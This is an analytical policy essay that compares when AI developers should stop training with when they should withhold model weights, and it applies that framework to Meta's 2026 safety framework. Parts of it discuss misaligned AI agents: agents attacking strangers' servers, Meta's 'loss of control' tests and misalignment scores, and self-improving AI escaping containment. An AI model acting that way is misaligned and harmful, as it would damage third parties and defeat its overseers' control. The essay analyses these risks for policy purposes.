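Suppose Alder has a finished model with a score of 3. Publishing it would cause 3 × 6 = 18 units of expected harm, which is below Alder's limit of 24. Another year of training would produce a model with a score of 9, and holding that model without publishing it would cause 9 × 3 = 27 units. Alder should publish the model it has and stop training. For any given model, Alder's release threshold is still lower than its stop threshold, but it has to stop development before it has withheld a model.

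### How much danger justifies stopping

Let D be what the public gains from another period of development compared with a pause. As before, p is the chance that the model is dangerous and H is the harm from publishing a dangerous model. While the developer holds it, a share f of that harm escapes anyway. The simple model of theft put f at about 1% a year with good security and 13% with poor security. A company that sells access should add the harm that customers do after getting past its filters. Finally, M is the expected harm from the model's own acts during the period. The developer should stop if:

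pfH + M > D

It should therefore stop if the chance of danger is above:

(D − M) ÷ (fH)

With the invented numbers H = 1,000, D = 5 and M = 0, and the earlier release bar of about 0.1%, the results are:

| Share of release harm that escapes (f) | Stop if p is above | Compared with the release bar |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | about 500 times higher |
| 13% | 4% | about 38 times higher |
| 100% | 0.5% | about 5 times higher |

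A bar of 50% would let a developer continue with a model that is as likely as not to be dangerous in the hands of the public. This is less reckless than it looks, because a developer with good security keeps the model out of almost everyone's hands. The assumption that M is zero is harder to defend, given what agents did in the summer of 2026.

The 500-fold gap is the product of three factors:

- Irreversibility contributes a factor of about 20, because the release bar would be 2% if the developer could recall the weights.
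- Exposure contributes a factor of 5. A dangerous model that the developer published and then recalled would do 50 units of harm, while a well-guarded held model does 10.
- The assumed benefits contribute another factor of 5, because a period of development is worth 5 and a period of public access only 1.

With poor security, a dangerous held model does 130 units of harm, more than a recalled release would do. Theft is also irreversible, so a developer that cites irreversibility as a reason to withhold weights has to count it against keeping them on badly protected servers. If everything escapes, irreversibility and exposure cancel out, and the remaining fivefold gap comes entirely from the assumption that development is worth more than access.

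Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* warns against "seemingly precise" claims about catastrophic risk and recommends examining the paths to a catastrophe. That is a good reason to distrust any of these percentages taken alone. The width of the gap is more reliable, because H appears in both bars and almost cancels out when we divide one by the other. A developer that can't tell whether a disaster would do 1,000 or 100,000 units of harm can still defend a wide gap if M is small. It has to defend its estimate of f, which depends on fairly ordinary facts about locks and staff access, and its view of how much more valuable continued development is than release.

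M works differently because it doesn't depend on p. An agent can attack a stranger's servers whether or not the model would help a terrorist. If M is 2.5, the stop bar for a poorly guarded model falls from about 4% to 1.9%. If M is about 4.9, the stop bar equals the release bar, so there is no gap. Once M exceeds 5, the developer should stop even if it is certain that nobody could misuse the weights, unless it can reduce M, for example by running fewer agents or cutting off their internet access.

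### Whose benefits count

The easiest way to widen the gap is to increase D. Suppose a developer adds 50 units of its own expected revenue to D. With poor security, its stop bar rises from 4% to 42%. With good security, the bar rises to 550%, which means the developer would continue even if it knew the model was dangerous. Even then, M would have to reach 55 before the developer had a reason to stop.

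Revenue isn't a good measure of what the public gains. Customers pay for a model because it is useful to them, but D already includes that usefulness, so adding the payments counts it twice. Revenue that a company takes from a competitor may bring the public no benefit.

A company that sells access also has a private reason to set its release bar low. Publishing the weights would lose it sales, and if it subtracts those losses from the benefit of release, it may conclude that it should never publish. Self-interest therefore widens its gap by raising the development bar and lowering the release bar. For a company that profits from openness, self-interest raises both bars. Hindustan Times' *Don't close the doors on open-weight AI* notes that Meta's open models undercut its closed rivals without hurting its advertising business, and that Nvidia benefits when many small developers need chips.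 It adds that Anthropic's preferred remedies, including chip controls and mandatory testing, favour companies that already own computing power.

None of this requires bad faith. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute Europe says in Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that many of these views on safety are "very genuinely held", though he also thinks OpenAI and Anthropic are commercially vulnerable to cheaper open-weight models. A company can sincerely believe that its work is worth 55 to the public when an outsider would put it at 5.

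Meta's April 2026 framework leaves room for this mistake. Meta says it weighs the benefits of its models to society, mentions revenue as something it might be able to measure, and admits that how much economic benefits matter to society is partly subjective. It doesn't say whether its own revenue counts as a benefit to society.

D also depends on what other developers do. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building AI either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". If staying ahead of such powers accounts for 3 of the 5 units, a pause that they verifiably joined would reduce D to 2 and lower the stop bar with poor security from 4% to 1.5%. A developer that relies on this part of D should therefore want such an agreement and be ready to stop sooner if it gets one.

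### Tests for a principled gap

No developer can calculate these quantities exactly, but a developer that based its gap on them would behave differently from one that only wanted to keep working.

A developer with a principled reason for a wide gap would publish an estimate of the harm it expects from models whose weights it withholds, because the width of the gap depends on that estimate. Even a rough range, such as "between 1% and 15% of the harm from a release", would give outsiders something to dispute. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* complained in September 2025 that decisions to release weights rested solely on developers' judgement, with no shared standards. Decisions to continue development also rest solely on developers' judgement and lack shared standards.

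Its security would improve as its models moved up through the gap. A more capable model can do more harm and attracts better thieves, and if H doubles, f has to halve to keep the stop bar where it was. Anthropic recently did something of this kind. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) reports that Anthropic postponed the initial training of its next leading model from November to January, partly to protect the weights better. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the delay.

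Misalignment would have its own trigger because M is a separate term in the formula. A model with modest uplift can still have an M larger than D, and a stop rule based only on uplift would miss that case.

The formula covers one period, so its answer holds only for that period. A principled developer would set a date to decide again whether to publish the model, keep holding it or delete it. Withholding an old model after others have published better ones is a good sign of a commercial motive. According to the Manhattan Institute, the leading American laboratories keep even their older models closed, partly because they fear that others will distil them. Companies have no duty to give away their work, but they can't attribute the decision to withhold such models to the danger of release.

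The company's stop condition would have to be one that a model it might build could meet. This rules out a bar of 550%, and also a condition that the company can escape by changing its plans or definitions.

Finally, the developer wouldn't loosen a threshold just because a model was about to cross it. Thresholds can change for good reasons, such as better security that lowers f, but the developer should be able to say which quantity changed and what it learned.

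### Applying the tests to Meta

Meta's 2026 framework does better than the 2025 version on most of these tests, but neither passes them all.

| Test | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate of harm from held models | None | No figure, but regular assessments of internal use |
| Security that rises within the gap | Tighter access at higher tiers, with a weaker guarantee at Critical | Similar, but Meta must validate safeguards before it continues developing a Critical model |
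| Separate trigger for misalignment | None | Yes, under loss of control |
| Time limit or review | None for a held model | Yearly review of the framework, but no time limit for a held model |
| Reachable stop condition | Hard to reach, and dependent on deployment plans | Easier to reach, but with few worked examples |
| Thresholds not loosened when a model approaches | Not applicable to a first version | Doubtful |

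The biggest improvement concerns misalignment. In 2026, Meta added loss of control as a risk domain, with tests in two stages. A model reaches the first checkpoint if, for example, it can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional at least two hours. Meta then tests it on harder work, such as research typical of a senior engineer improving AI at the company. Meta also watches for a substantial acceleration in AI progress, and suggests looking for models that reach the top of at least two new benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of the benchmarks' publication.

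Meta's criteria for the model's own tendencies are less reassuring. As an illustration, it would accept a model that scores at least 40% on MASK, a test of honesty, and at most 50% on the Agent Misalignment test. If a higher Agent Misalignment score means more misbehaviour, as the ceiling implies, a model could misbehave in half of the test cases and still qualify. Such tests usually create temptations on purpose, so the rate in ordinary work might be far lower. But Meta doesn't explain how to use the score to estimate the harm from thousands of agents.

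Meta describes when it would restrict deployment much more clearly than when it would restrict development. In cybersecurity, a model is High if, for example, it breaks into a realistic corporate network from start to finish without setting off an alarm. Meta gives no comparable example for Critical. In loss of control, a model that fails the harder tests goes through "additional analysis" to determine whether it is High or Critical. An outsider could therefore tell roughly when Meta ought to hold a model back from customers, but not when it ought to stop training.

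Meta may need an answer soon. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports that Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, warned in November that "superintelligence is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research. He said a good outcome probably required the whole industry to leave its "default path". Under the April framework, the chief AI officer and the director of alignment and risk assign each model's tier. If Wang is right, the people who apply the stop rule will soon have to decide whether a model triggers it. They have told the public little about how they would decide.

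Meta treats unfinished tests more strictly for deployment than for development, with some justification. It provisionally rates a model High if the model does well on simple hacking challenges, and will not deploy it before completing harder tests. It has no such default for development. Waiting for the results makes sense before a release because a short delay does little harm. A short pause in training might not do much more harm, though, and the case for one is strongest when the missing results concern what the model does on its own.

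The timing of the 2026 revision is the most suspicious part, because Meta softened its response to High models just as it wanted to release one, Muse Spark. But Meta also made both upper tiers easier to reach, which it didn't need to do if it only wanted permission to release Muse Spark.

Meta could have settled this by explaining the change. It promises to justify future changes in the change log, but in the April entry it describes the new thresholds without saying what it had learned that made them better. Anyone judging the release of Muse Spark Open would have to ask the same question about the newer framework Meta used for it.

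### The case for a wide gap

Developers can argue that they need capable models to build safeguards for capable models. In the earlier example, the improvement in testing saved 100 units of harm whenever the model was dangerous. A poorly guarded model does 130 units of harm by escaping, so the net harm is 30 and the stop bar rises from 4% to 17%. A well-guarded model does 10 units, so the safety work prevents more harm than the model causes at any p, and only M could justify stopping.

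In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues more broadly that the risks depend heavily on how people build AI, including how carefully they train a model and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. He calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" (quoted in Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn*), but adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it could not build AI safely.

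In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi objects that Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that good practice and moderate caution can make the risk acceptable. The blogger grants that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but doubts they will do the same for much more capable ones, where a wide gap matters most. If safeguards fail to keep up, M grows and the benefits of the safety research no longer outweigh its harms, perhaps without the developer noticing.

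Amodei's proposals for legislation partly answer the suspicion that this position is merely convenient. He wants outsiders to test models, risk assessments to cover internal training, and the law to allow training to be blocked when capabilities pass certain limits without better safeguards. He also suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before they use a more capable model to improve its successors. Anthropic plans to try a 14-day wait on its own. Anthropic may be unable to wait longer without falling behind competitors that don't wait at all, but the shorter wait also shows how much the width of a voluntary gap depends on competition.

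The widest gap is in a plan that the writer Scott Alexander wants to keep possible. According to *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026), by Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, the more responsible companies would build very powerful AI as early as they could, then work on its safety and release it "at the last possible moment" before less careful competitors caught up. If those competitors are going to build it anyway, the time before they catch up may be all anyone has to make it safe.

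Buterin replies that this is equivalent to openly racing for dominance, because both plans assume that "we are the good guys". A more practical worry is that the plan has no stop threshold and keeps the world's most valuable weights in storage while nobody knows how to make the model safe, so both f and M in the formula may be at their highest. If two companies follow the plan, each also shortens the other's lead.

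### Stopping development before restricting weights

danielms (2026) takes the opposite view in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem*, arguing that governments should first stop frontier development, which doesn't require them to ban open weights. He argues that the greatest danger is AI that repeatedly improves itself until nobody can contain it. In his view, current open-weight models aren't capable enough to start that process, and companies outside the frontier lack the computing power to start it with those models. danielms discloses that he works for a company that serves open-weight models.

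This is the exception to the exposure argument, and it has the same structure as Alder's choice between publishing a model that scores 3 and training one that scores 9. If M already exceeds D at the frontier, stricter rules on publishing weaker models will not help much. danielms adds that internal frontier models are far ahead of open-weight ones at AI research, and the gap is probably widening. AISI's finding that open models are catching up in cybersecurity doesn't contradict this, because AISI measured a different skill and did not measure every laboratory's internal models.

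But the argument is only about self-improvement. A model far too weak to improve itself could still help someone make a biological weapon, and a halt to development would not settle whether to release the weights of finished models. danielms is also writing about *current* open-weight models, and his reason for leaving open weights alone will weaken if companies keep training and later publish what are now internal models.

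His claim that companies will not regulate themselves is harder to dismiss. He points to a bill in Congress that would pause advanced AI development. If he is right, a wide gap in a company's policy has no real upper limit, and only a law can set one.

### Closed first, open later

A middle position accepts the lower release bar but wants withholding to end. The Manhattan Institute proposes giving American laboratories the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against security threats, including the theft of their models. In return, the laboratories would commit to publishing capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation.

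This fits the option-value argument well, because the developer waits for a specific piece of information and then acts on it. It would also expose a developer that withheld weights for commercial reasons, since the company would have to publish any model that had passed. The obvious risk is that a schedule puts pressure on the evaluators. Even according to the proposal, the target may be narrow, because the published models must be good enough to compete with Chinese ones and safe enough to release without giving away the laboratories' valuable methods.

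Alexander thinks something similar happens without a rule. In *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he estimates that closed models lead open ones by about six months. If closed models were under control and open ones became dangerous, that lead would leave time to warn people and prepare. This hope is more reasonable for cybersecurity than for biology, where defences take longer to build, so an evaluation before a scheduled release would have to allow for cancelling the release as well as delaying it.

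### Rejecting the lower bar

Many advocates of open weights oppose a legal ban on releasing them, but that doesn't commit them to rejecting a lower bar. CBS News reports that in July more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter urging policymakers not to prohibit open-weight models. The companies acknowledged "real and distinct risks" but argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. A company could sign that letter and still withhold its own weights at a lower level of risk than it would accept in development.

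In *An open letter to Dario*, Gold (2026) goes much further and calls for a law requiring companies to publish the weights of any model they offer to the public. Models kept inside the company would be exempt, and governments could still have access to them. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to publish the weights of Fable on the day it went on sale. Gold expects this to slow the race and admits it would require real sacrifice from Anthropic.

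The best argument for his proposal is that companies would have less reason to spend billions on training a model if they could no longer charge a premium for exclusive access to it. A developer that had counted 50 units of revenue in D would lose most of them, and with poor security its stop bar would fall from 42% towards 4%. That could reasonably appeal to someone who thinks commercial pressure is the main cause of the danger.

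Gold's law has a drawback for models in the gap. At present, a company can sell filtered access to a model that is too dangerous to publish. Under the law, it would have to either publish the model or keep it from the public. Publishing it would raise f to 100%. If the company instead kept the model for its own research, outsiders would learn less about it, and the company could still use it to build the next one.
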